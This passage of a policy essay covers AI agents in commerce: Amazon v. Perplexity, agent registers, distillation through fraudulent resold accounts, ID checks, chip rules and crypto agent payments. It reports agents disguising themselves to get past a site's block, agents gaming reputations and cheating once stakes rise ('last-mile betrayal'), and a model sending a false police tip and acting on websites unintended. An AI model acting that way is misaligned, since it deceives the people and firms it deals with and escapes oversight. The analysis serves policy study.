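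They recommend that firms use a shared way of identifying agents, keep a log that shows any tampering, and sign the records of their own agents' actions. Signing commits a firm to its account of events, though the account may still be false.

It would help more if the currency firm had to sign a receipt for each instruction it received and also sign each instruction it sent. Hyundai Card would then hold a signed receipt for Frankfurt, and the bank would hold a signed instruction for Madrid. Together, they would show where the account changed, even if the currency firm deleted its log.

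Firms can also disagree about what accurate records mean. Reid and colleagues warn that two organisations may use a word such as "authorised" differently. Hyundai Card might use it to mean that an agent may ask for a price, while the bank thinks it means the agent may trade. Every signature would be valid, and both logs would be accurate. The firms would have to agree on definitions before their agents started work.

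Separate records also help people hide illegal activity. Tomašev and colleagues note that someone with an illegal aim can split it into harmless-looking tasks, so that no single agent sees the whole plan. A sanctioned buyer could order a machine as forty spare parts, through ten agents and ten suppliers. Each supplier might check its own delegation chain perfectly and still not notice that the parts make up a machine, because that becomes clear only when someone links all ten chains to one principal.

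### Reliability profiles

Even if every credential in the chain were valid, the bank would not know how often the currency firm's agent makes mistakes. An agent with valid credentials that makes 100 trades a day and gets 99% of them right will still make about one mistake a day.

A reliability profile would record an agent's performance separately from its identity and authority. Tomašev and colleagues propose something close to this. Instead of one overall score, an agent would have a portfolio of signed credentials, each covering a particular kind of work. It might have excellent results for translating contracts and none for trading currency. The bank could then set its own standard for each job, and a stricter one for larger sums.

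A useful profile would have to include the number of attempts it covers. An agent that has made 50 trades without an error could still have a true error rate of nearly 6 per cent. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 trades without an error. The profile should also include the agent's version, because a new model or new instructions could make the old results irrelevant.

Operators would have reasons to manipulate their profiles. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and that a customer can report false failures to harm a competitor. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent behaves well until the stakes are high and then cheats. Three hundred honest trades of €1,000 are therefore weak evidence that an agent will be honest in a trade of €500,000.

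Profiles could shut out newcomers too. A new two-person operator can't build a record if every bank asks for one first, even if its agent is good. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents with little standing work under low limits and close supervision, and give them more freedom as their results improve. Reid and colleagues recommend shared test environments to find faults that appear only when different firms' agents interact. These could also give a new operator its first results before any customer risks money on its agent.

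## Amazon v. Perplexity: agents that do not declare themselves

A credential helps an accepting firm only if the agent presents it. An agent that works inside its user's browser can pass for the user, and its operator may want it to. Perplexity, an AI start-up, released such an agent in 2025 in its web browser, Comet. Amazon sued, and the case raises the question of whether an agent needs a website's permission when it already has its user's.

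### Shopping inside a customer's account

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Smith describes how Comet's agent, the Assistant, works.

1. She logs in to her Amazon account in Comet and asks the Assistant to find one.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
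4. The Assistant follows them in her browser, so Amazon receives requests from her computer and her account.

Perplexity could have told Amazon in the browser's user-agent line that the Assistant was active, but it declined to. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the label would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

Amazon alleges that the concealment dates back to November 2024, when a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to Retail Insight Network. Amazon also says that the two companies agreed that year to pause such shopping, and that Perplexity later resumed it with Comet's agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier. Perplexity released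 a version of Comet that got past it within 24 hours, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the browser's label to get past the barrier.

### Whose access was it?

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1984 American anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

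On 9 March 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. The judge had earlier called it a close decision. She accepted that customers had allowed the Assistant into their accounts, but found that Amazon had not allowed it and that customers' permission could not replace Amazon's (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The staff time Amazon had spent building tools to block Comet cost well over the $5,000 threshold.

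Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number without anyone thinking Apple has entered Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) reports that Perplexity warned in its brief that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that people choose to install.

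Amazon answered that Safari doesn't decide what to click. Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, so Amazon held Perplexity responsible for what the Assistant does. Amazon relied on a 2016 Ninth Circuit ruling that found Power Ventures liable. Power gathered people's social-media contacts on one page. With its users' consent, it caused messages to go out through Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop.

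On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, and the judges regarded the Assistant as a tool that the customer used to access Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but on this evidence it did not enter Amazon's servers. The Power Ventures ruling didn't settle the point because the court in that case had assumed that Power had access and discussed whether it was authorised.

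The judges also worried that if Perplexity's access was illegal, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy a kettle might be guilty of helping it break the law. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm unpersuasive. Amazon's witnesses claimed that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, a harm the court thought too abstract. Only one of the security risks in the statement from Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

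Smith stresses that the decision is narrow. It covers only the CFAA and its California counterpart, on the evidence so far, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

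The lawsuit continues in the district court without the injunction. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon uses the complaint to accuse Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it, since the appeal depended on what those servers did.

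### The customer's permission and the site's

The customer can permit an agent to use what is hers, such as her order history and her money, but Amazon can decide who uses its computers and on what terms. The district court held that the Assistant needed permission from both. The Ninth Circuit found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not reach the question of whether Perplexity had permission, and it did not rule that the customer's permission alone was enough.

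Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service, as the court pointed out. An agent could therefore comply with the CFAA and still lead its user to break her contract with Amazon. Amazon might then close her account, which would hurt her more than it would hurt the agent's operator.

There is a good case that the customer's permission should be enough when she could do the same thing by hand and would bear most of the loss from a mistake. If she may look up five kettles and buy the cheapest, it is hard to see why the shop should decide whether she uses an agent to do it. Amazon compares agents to food-delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement, but a delivery app sells the restaurant's food through its own service, whereas the Assistant uses the customer's existing Amazon account.

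A user's permission shouldn't be enough when the agent's work mainly affects other people. An agent that reads her social-media account also reads messages from friends, who haven't agreed to that. A bank account is an intermediate case, because the money is hers but the bank may have to deal with a payment she later disputes.

Even when her permission is enough, the site's owner has good reasons to want to know that an agent is present. The owner may need to distinguish the agent from a thief's software, or find its operator when something goes wrong. But the owner can also use this information to refuse the agent. Amazon wanted the Assistant labeled so that Amazon could block it, and Perplexity had an obvious reason to leave the label off. Operators will have little reason to identify their agents if sites then refuse them, as some shops already do.

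### Which firms let outside agents in

Soon after its dispute with Perplexity, Amazon had another with Meta, a much larger company. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Amazon blocked it twelve days later, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service.

| Accepting firm | Outside agent | Policy | Reasons or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Perplexity's Comet | Refuses it | Agents must act openly and have Amazon's agreement |
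| Amazon | Meta's Muse | Blocks it | Doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details |
| JPMorgan Chase | Any outside agent | Bars it from customer accounts | Can't verify identity, worries about liability |
| Billtrust | BILL's payment agent | Admits it in a pilot | Visa's protocol identifies it, and a buyer has approved the invoice |

TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents. Meta's agent, Muse, still places many orders at other shops, which are either more willing to accept agents or less able to recognise them.

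Meta defends Muse by saying that it can use passwords and payment details without seeing them and asks the user to approve each purchase. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, points out that Amazon can't check these safeguards because they operate inside Muse. Daodu also describes x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof that lets a website require proof of who is behind an agent, tied to a government identity document and a biometric signature. This would answer JPMorgan's worry about identity, but it seems excessive for someone comparing prices, since shops don't normally ask for identification before showing them.

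British regulators have so far focused their pressure on the agents' operators. In October 2026, the four main digital regulators reminded companies that existing law still applies, and in November they told companies to talk to them "early and openly" before launching personal agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, welcomes this but complains that nobody senior in the UK government has published a position on agents that use public services.

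### Is Amazon managing risk or protecting its business?

Banks dropped small correspondents mostly because vetting them cost more than the banks earned from their business. Cost doesn't explain Amazon's treatment of Muse. Amazon knows that Meta runs it, the two companies already do business together, and Amazon could afford a thorough security review. If cost were the problem, Amazon would probably admit the largest operators and turn away the smallest.

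Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. Its advertising business brings in $68.6 billion by showing people advertisements while they browse (PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* (2026)). An agent sent to buy the cheapest kettle doesn't look at them. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, and Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote those and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). One of Amazon's complaints about Muse is that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which concerns both service to customers and who gets to recommend products to them. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, treats the dispute as a contest over who keeps the relationship with the customer.

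The security concerns are real. An agent that sends screenshots of a customer's account to another company exposes the customer's data, and Louck and colleagues showed that a false product claim can trick many shopping agents. Both motives probably play a part. The best way to tell how much each matters would be to see how Amazon responds to an agent that identified itself and passed an independent security test. Amazon's spokesperson said that agents should respect a site's decision "about whether or not to participate", which suggests that Amazon could still refuse such an agent.

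### Who loses when a site blocks agents

Shoppers who want to compare prices are the clearest losers. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity, gives comparison shopping as an example use of the Assistant. Nobody seems to have measured how much money agents save shoppers on Amazon. The savings could be small, and an agent that is tricked could cost its user more than it saves.

There is even less evidence about other groups, but some effects are easy to foresee. Meta has lawyers and an existing relationship with Amazon, but a two-person operator would have to ask every large shop for permission and might never get a reply. Someone who runs an open-source agent on her own computer is her own operator, so there is no company to sign an agreement for the agent.

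A ban may also be especially hard on some disabled customers. A shopper who can't use a mouse, or who struggles with a crowded page, may benefit much more from an agent than other customers do. If she has to place the order by hand, she may effectively have to shop elsewhere. Sites could exempt assistive tools, but they would need a way to tell them from other agents without demanding medical evidence from the user.

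### A register of agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations admit only registered agents. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would enter every agent in an independent register and tie it to at least one identified person or company. Each agent would also have a set of machine-readable legal rules, which software would check whenever the agent acted.

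They argue mainly that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it. They also expect firms to be reluctant to use agents if the law makes firms strictly liable (liable even without fault) and gives them no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

A register would help the glove wholesaler find someone to call. It would help less with an agent in a customer's own browser, because the wholesaler can't refuse an unregistered agent it mistakes for a human. A strict rule against unregistered agents would mostly catch those that disclose their status. It would also increase the incentive to hide, unless registration were cheap and open to individuals as well as companies. Registration alone wouldn't oblige Amazon to let any agent in.

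### A right to send an agent

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose such an obligation. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to let software act in her name and do what she may already do in her account. She can withdraw that permission at any time. The right doesn't cover general scraping, bypassing security checks, or collecting other people's data beyond what the task requires.

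They compare three arrangements. Under platform control, the site may refuse any agent. Under user control, the customer may send any agent. Under certified delegation, the site must admit agents that meet a verifiable standard and may refuse the rest. To qualify, an agent would need the user's explicit authorisation, auditable records, limits on how fast it sends requests, and adequate security. It would also have to collect as little data as possible.

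Their economic model has three parties: the user, the agent's maker and the platform. Each invests before they bargain over the gains, and no contract written in advance can cover everything. The maker might spend months adapting an agent to one shop, only for the shop to block it or demand most of the proceeds. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and a maker who expects it may never build the agent.

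In a simplified example with invented figures, an agent adapted to one shop would create gains of $120,000, and the adaptation would cost the maker $50,000. The model divides gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds when the three parties join one at a time, taken over all six possible orders.

Under platform control, the three parties create no value until all of them have joined. The last to join therefore adds the whole $120,000. Each party is last in two of the six possible joining orders, so each gets $40,000. The maker would lose $10,000, so it doesn't build the agent.

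Suppose that under user control, the user and the maker can create $90,000 without the platform's cooperation. The platform now adds $30,000 in the two orders where it joins last and nothing in the other four, for an average of $10,000. The user and the maker get $55,000 each, so the maker makes a $5,000 profit and builds the agent.

The maker of an undeclared agent has less reason to make it safe. Suppose a careless agent would do $20,000 of harm to other customers, and $3,000 of extra security work would prevent all of it. The maker bears none of the harm, so it skips the work unless certification requires it.

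| | Platform control | User control | Certified delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's share of the gains | $40,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| Cost of adaptation | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of security work | none | none | $3,000 |
| Maker's profit | −$10,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Does the maker build it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to other customers | none | $20,000 | none |
| Net gain to everyone | $0 | $50,000 | $67,000 |

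Certified delegation does best with these figures, but another arrangement could easily do better with different ones. If a certificate cost $6,000 more, the maker would lose $4,000 and drop out. A fixed fee like this would burden small makers most, as the cost of vetting burdened small banks. If careless agents did no harm, certification would only add expense.

Zhang and Xu find no arrangement that is always best. They favour giving platforms more control where agents could damage a network or expose other people's data, and giving users more control where users and agent makers create most of the value. Their simulations illustrate the argument and don't estimate the effects of any real dispute. A shop seems better suited to certified delegation than a social network.

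The proposal also depends on who certifies the agents. A lax certifier would force Amazon to admit its customers' badly built agents, and a certifier that Amazon controlled could keep rivals out. Perplexity would presumably have to identify the Assistant to Amazon, since Amazon can't honour a certificate it never sees. In return, Amazon could no longer refuse the Assistant just because it is software.

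### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. It took two months for anyone to detect and report the incident, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

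If the model had declared itself, the police could have seen at once that software had sent the tip and which company ran it, and they could have called Anthropic in July. The site could also have sent an automatic receipt to the operator's published address, giving Anthropic a chance to notice the tip.

A declared identity wouldn't have shown whether the tip was true or whether anyone wanted it sent. It might even have made the tip seem more credible than it deserved, because Anthropic is well known and its signature would have been genuine. The police also can't sensibly refuse everyone without a credential, because a witness who fears a murderer has good reason to stay anonymous. A rule that demanded identification to keep out undeclared software would keep out that witness too.

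### Limits that apply to everyone

Tom Loosemore, of the consultancy Public Digital, expects that many agents will be impossible to tell apart from their users. His briefing note for managers, *Know Your Agent* (2026), therefore recommends two sets of controls. When an agent declares itself, the firm checks its operator and its permission. For any action with serious consequences, the firm also applies the same safeguards whether a person or an agent is acting: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the user, a receipt, and a way to undo the action.

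Firms would have to change what they infer from a login. Loosemore advises them to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, but not as proof that a human performed the action.

The glove wholesaler could apply this without detecting agents. It might accept any order for up to 20 cases from an established customer. An order for 400 would wait until somebody at the clinics confirmed it, and the clinics could cancel until the lorry left on Thursday. This would catch an oversized order whether it came from a tricked agent, someone with a stolen password or an employee who typed an extra zero. An agent from any developer, from Meta to a hobbyist, could place orders without first getting onto an approved list.

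The confirmation has to reach a person. If the wholesaler emails a link and the clinics' agent can read their email, the agent may click the link. A phone call to a number already on file is safer, as is a prompt on a device that the agent can't operate. Confirmations also take up honest human customers' time, and people who get too many will approve them without reading, so the wholesaler should save them for orders that are unusually large or hard to reverse.

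These controls suit purchases better than police tips. An anonymous witness has no user account, so the police have nobody to ask for confirmation. They must investigate a tip before acting on it anyway. Loosemore himself doubts whether methods used for payments will work for benefits, health care and complaints.

Limits on single actions also do little to control volume. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400 per cent after a company launched an AI service for challenging them, according to Loosemore's briefing note. People had asked for those objections and would presumably have confirmed each one, but the municipality had trouble finding enough staff to read them.

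A confirmation also doesn't show who is really buying. If a sanctioned buyer orders gloves through a front company, someone at the front company will confirm the order.

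## Resold model accounts and crypto wallets: customers who escape screening

AI companies have trouble with front companies too. Citing national security, Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February 2026 it announced that three Chinese laboratories had been using Claude anyway.

### 24,000 false accounts

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They wanted Claude's answers for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objected because competitors it had refused as customers were copying Claude's most valuable abilities.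 It also thinks the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What led Anthropic to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass censorship | Data attached to requests, which pointed to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
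| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request data, shared infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax made about four-fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

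The laboratories gained access to Claude through resellers, which sell access to it and to other companies' models. One reseller ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Much like a bank with undisclosed nested customers, Anthropic could vet only the account holder, while somebody else used the model.

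Anthropic has an interest in this story because it competes with the three laboratories and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It described its evidence but did not publish the records, although it says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms.

None of the laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, American officials accused the company of distilling American models. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and added that distillation is common in both countries. Both claims could be true if Chinese companies distil only their own models. A later American advisory named six firms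 and linked particular models to each. According to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, China rejected the advisory too but did not answer the allegations against individual companies.

### Why each account looked ordinary

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, for a total of sixteen million. A developer testing a program might make 670 in a day. The requests also looked harmless, like ones any consultancy might make. In an example that Anthropic wrote to resemble them, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete reasoning.

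Anthropic found the pattern only by comparing accounts. Hundreds of accounts sent variations on one request tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times. A provider that checks each customer at sign-up and then watches each account separately would miss these connections.

Comparing accounts can also flag honest people. If 300 students do the same exercise on the same evening over a university's network, their accounts will send nearly identical requests at nearly the same time. A company that sells an app built on Claude also looks odd, because it repeatedly sends the same instructions on behalf of users Anthropic has never vetted. This kind of nesting is lawful, and AI companies earn much of their money from it. A suspicious pattern is therefore a good reason to question the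 account holders, and the university could easily answer by naming the course.

Anthropic has since built tools to detect coordinated activity, and it shares technical signs of these campaigns with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. It also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which impostors had exploited most. Students and new founders tend to have little money and few official documents, so the tighter checks probably burden honest people in those groups most.

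### Resold access and cyberattacks

Cyberattackers, like laboratories, seem to buy resold access. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency thinks attackers' costs have fallen because hacking software is easy to get and works with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which a program sends requests to a model.

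The NCSC's warning, published as *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about attacks in general, and Martin's report of it gives no number for attacks that used resold access. Better customer checks would not stop an attacker who runs an open model on his own computer, because no provider is there to check him. The NCSC emphasises defence more, and says ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

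### Passports, selfies and company numbers

AI companies have begun to ask some customers who they are. The table compares the requirements in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who must verify | Users of certain products, models and programmes | Users of certain capabilities, or anyone picked out by a safety check |
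| A person | Physical government ID from a supported country, and a selfie if requested | Physical government photo ID from most countries, and sometimes a live selfie |
| An organisation | Legal name, address, official documents, and a registration or tax number if requested | Legal name, address, registration number, and a person's ID |
| Limit per person | One account or organisation | None stated |
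| After a refusal | No details of the decision, and an appeal only where OpenAI offers one | Several attempts, then a request for help |

OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person matters most for resellers. Under an earlier version, one ID could verify an organisation every 90 days, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI may soon require a verified ID to access future AI models*. A reseller that wanted 20,000 verified accounts within a year would have needed about 5,000 people then, but needs 20,000 now. The limit applies only where OpenAI requires verification, though, and customers who fail it can keep the access they already have.

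These checks establish that a real person holds the ID and that a company exists, but not whom the person works for or who will use the account. OpenAI may ask the person to show that the organisation authorised them to complete the verification, which would help detect an impostor. Neither company's published requirements include identifying the beneficial owner, so a shell company with a registration number and a willing employee might well pass.

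TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worry about what will happen to their data. Persona, a specialist firm, holds the images of their IDs and faces. Anthropic can look at the images, for instance to decide an appeal, but says it does not copy them or train models on them. It will hand over data where the law requires. This arrangement keeps the images off Anthropic's own systems, but it means one company stores images of many people's passports.

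### Chips that a Chinese company rents abroad

A laboratory that can't buy advanced American chips may be able to rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, concluded in 2009 that they did not cover computing power provided over a network, and confirmed this in 2014. Until November 2026 a data centre in a third country could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that required a licence for export to China, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

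A new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as stopping companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if three things are true:

- it is exporting or transferring advanced chips covered by the rule, anywhere in the world;
- it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power;
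- that power will go "to or for" companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

The threshold is 12 million units of a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, would reach it. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several buildings.

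The rule also covers chips whose use changes after export. If a data centre in Dubai starts with local customers and later rents most of its capacity to a Chinese company, it may then need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get one, or they risk losing access to future exports.

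The ultimate-parent test stops a Chinese company from getting around the rule by renting through a Singapore branch, but it works less well against a middleman with no Chinese parent. The words "to or for" seem to cover computing power that a middleman buys on a Chinese company's behalf, but only if the supplier knows about the arrangement. Under American export law, a supplier that is aware an arrangement is highly probable counts as knowing about it, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence. Data centres therefore have a stronger reason to ask who their customers' customers are than New York banks had with Danske's Estonian branch.

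A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States can avoid this requirement, but an honest Malaysian firm can't, even if it serves only local hospitals. BIS is judging the firm by its country, as banks do when they de-risk.

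The rule covers renting chips. It does not stop a laboratory from buying Claude's answers through a reseller, so Anthropic still has to find those customers itself.

### Paying five cents without an account

With crypto payments, a seller may have no account holder to check. Suppose the dental clinics' agent wants this week's glove prices from a data service that charges five cents per lookup. A card payment that small would hardly be worth the fee, so the service uses x402, a payment protocol that the crypto company Coinbase started. The agent pays in a stablecoin from a wallet, the software that holds the private key controlling the tokens.

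1. The agent asks the service's website for the prices.
2. The website answers with code 402, an old and rarely used web code that means "payment required". It adds the price, the currency and the address to pay, in a form that software can read.
3. The wallet signs a payment of five cents, and the agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
4. The service checks the signature and sends the payment to the blockchain, a shared public ledger. It may hire a firm called a facilitator to do this.
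5. Once the payment goes through, the website sends the prices.

No step requires anyone's name. The service sees a wallet address, a string of characters that the wallet's software derives from a key. The signature on the payment doesn't show whether it came from the clinics, their agent's operator or a thief, and creating a new address is free.

This is sensible for five cents' worth of data, because the service is paid before it hands anything over, and a form asking for the clinics' registration number would cost both sides more than the data is worth. Gong explains that a software agent in ordinary finance can't trade until somebody opens an account and passes the bank's checks. Gong therefore expects people to experiment with paying agents mostly in crypto markets, where software can already control an address and trade, but warns that this doesn't make those markets safer.

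Daodu reports that AI agents have already made 13 million stablecoin payments on one blockchain, the XRP Ledger. If they averaged five cents, the total would be $650,000. But x402 doesn't limit payments to small sums, and the lack of a name matters much more when an agent pays $80,000 for a machine.

### Which business has to check

FATF extended its standards to crypto in 2018 and 2019. Its rules apply to a "virtual asset service provider", a business that does at least one of five things for other people: exchanging crypto for ordinary money, exchanging one crypto asset for another, transferring crypto, keeping it safe, or providing financial services when someone issues or sells it. Such a business must vet its customers much as a bank does. Each country decides the details in its own law, so the answers in this table are likely but not certain.

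| Party to the five-cent payment | What it does | Regulated provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange where the clinics bought the stablecoins | Swaps customers' dollars for tokens | Yes |
| Company that holds the clinics' keys for them | Keeps their tokens safe | Yes |
| Maker of a wallet that the clinics run themselves | Supplies software | Usually not |
| Agent's operator, if it controls customers' wallets | Keeps and transfers their tokens | Probably |
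| Facilitator | Checks the payment and sends it to the blockchain | Depends on how much control it has over the money |
| Data service | Sells its own product | No |

An operator could easily become a regulated business by accident. If a start-up lets customers load $50 into a wallet it controls so that its agent can pay for data, it is probably holding and transferring crypto for other people. If it let customers control the keys instead, it might fall outside the rules, and nobody would have to check the customers at that point.

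FATF also requires a regulated provider to include names when it sends crypto to another regulated provider for a customer. If the clinics pay from a wallet they control, no provider sends the payment, so no names go with it. The exchange that sold the stablecoins should still have the clinics' details. After a crime, police who can trace the tokens back to the exchange can ask it for those details, but the data service can't see them before it accepts the order.

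The data service must still obey sanctions law even though it falls outside FATF's definition. An American seller may not trade with a sanctioned buyer, whether or not the seller is a financial firm. The seller can check the buyer's wallet address against sanctions lists, but a buyer can create a new, unlisted address in seconds.

### Adding a name to the payment

Several projects try to tell the seller who is behind a wallet. One is Proof's x401 protocol, named after another web code, 401, which means a visitor has not proved who it is. With x401, a website could ask for proof of identity before asking for payment. The data service could require that proof for a $5,000 subscription but not for a five-cent query.

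An x402 payment travels inside an ordinary web request, so an operator could also sign the request with Web Bot Auth. The seller could then recognise the operator by its web address, but could not identify the clinics. Mao and colleagues describe AP2 as working with both blockchain and traditional payments, so an AP2 mandate could add evidence that a buyer had approved the purchase.

Some risks can be managed without knowing who the other party is. If the clinics' only worry is that their agent will pay for data that never arrives, escrow may be enough. Mao and colleagues describe a protocol from the crypto company Virtuals in which two agents sign their terms and the buyer's money goes into escrow. An evaluator agent then judges the delivery, and the protocol releases the money or returns it. Neither side needs the other's name, but both have to trust the evaluator, and an attacker who controlled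 it could release the money without a delivery. Escrow also doesn't stop a sanctioned buyer from making a purchase.

### Making a new identity expensive

Suppose a dishonest operator buys accounts for $5 each and makes $300 from each one before a firm bans it. After each ban, the operator can buy another account and earn another $295. Faster bans deter the operator only if they come before an account has made $5. Because new accounts are so cheap, the firm also has to suspect that any newcomer is someone it recently banned, so honest newcomers face lower limits and more questions.

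A firm can deter cheating by requiring a deposit for each account and keeping it if it catches the operator cheating. For cheating to lose money on average, the deposit has to exceed $590 if the firm catches half of cheaters, or $2,950 if it catches only one in ten. Honest operators get their money back, though at 10 per cent interest a $590 deposit costs them $59 a year. A reseller with 20,000 accounts would need $11.8 million to put down $590 on each.

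Deposits reveal little about an operator, who can pay one without giving a name. Crypto deposits are an exception, because anyone can read a public blockchain. If a competitor learns which address belongs to the clinics, it can see every payment from it, including which suppliers they use and when they buy. Using a fresh address for each purchase would prevent this, but it would also stop the clinics from building a record.

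Verifying organisations raises the price in a different way, because a reseller needs another real person or registered company for each account. Companies are fairly cheap to form, so a limit on accounts per person, like OpenAI's, raises the price more than requiring a company number does. Customers also give up much more privacy. A customer gives her passport and perhaps a picture of her face to a firm she didn't choose, and she can't replace her face if somebody steals the picture. Some people can't be verified at all, such as those from countries that OpenAI doesn't support.

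Shared records reduce what an identity is worth to a cheat. Suppose the dishonest operator could make $300 at each of ten firms. If the firms don't share records, one identity earns it $3,000, so paying $1,000 for a convincing one makes sense. If the first firm to ban the operator tells the other nine straight away, the identity earns $300 and the operator loses $700. For this to work, the shared record has to identify the person or company as well as the account.

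Sharing bans also spreads mistakes. If one firm wrongly bans a student for sending the same request as her classmates, ten firms could end up refusing her. She can't tell what to correct if the first firm gives no details of its decision. OpenAI, for example, gives none when it refuses a verification. Firms that share bans should therefore also share the reason for each ban and the outcome of any appeal, and delete old entries.

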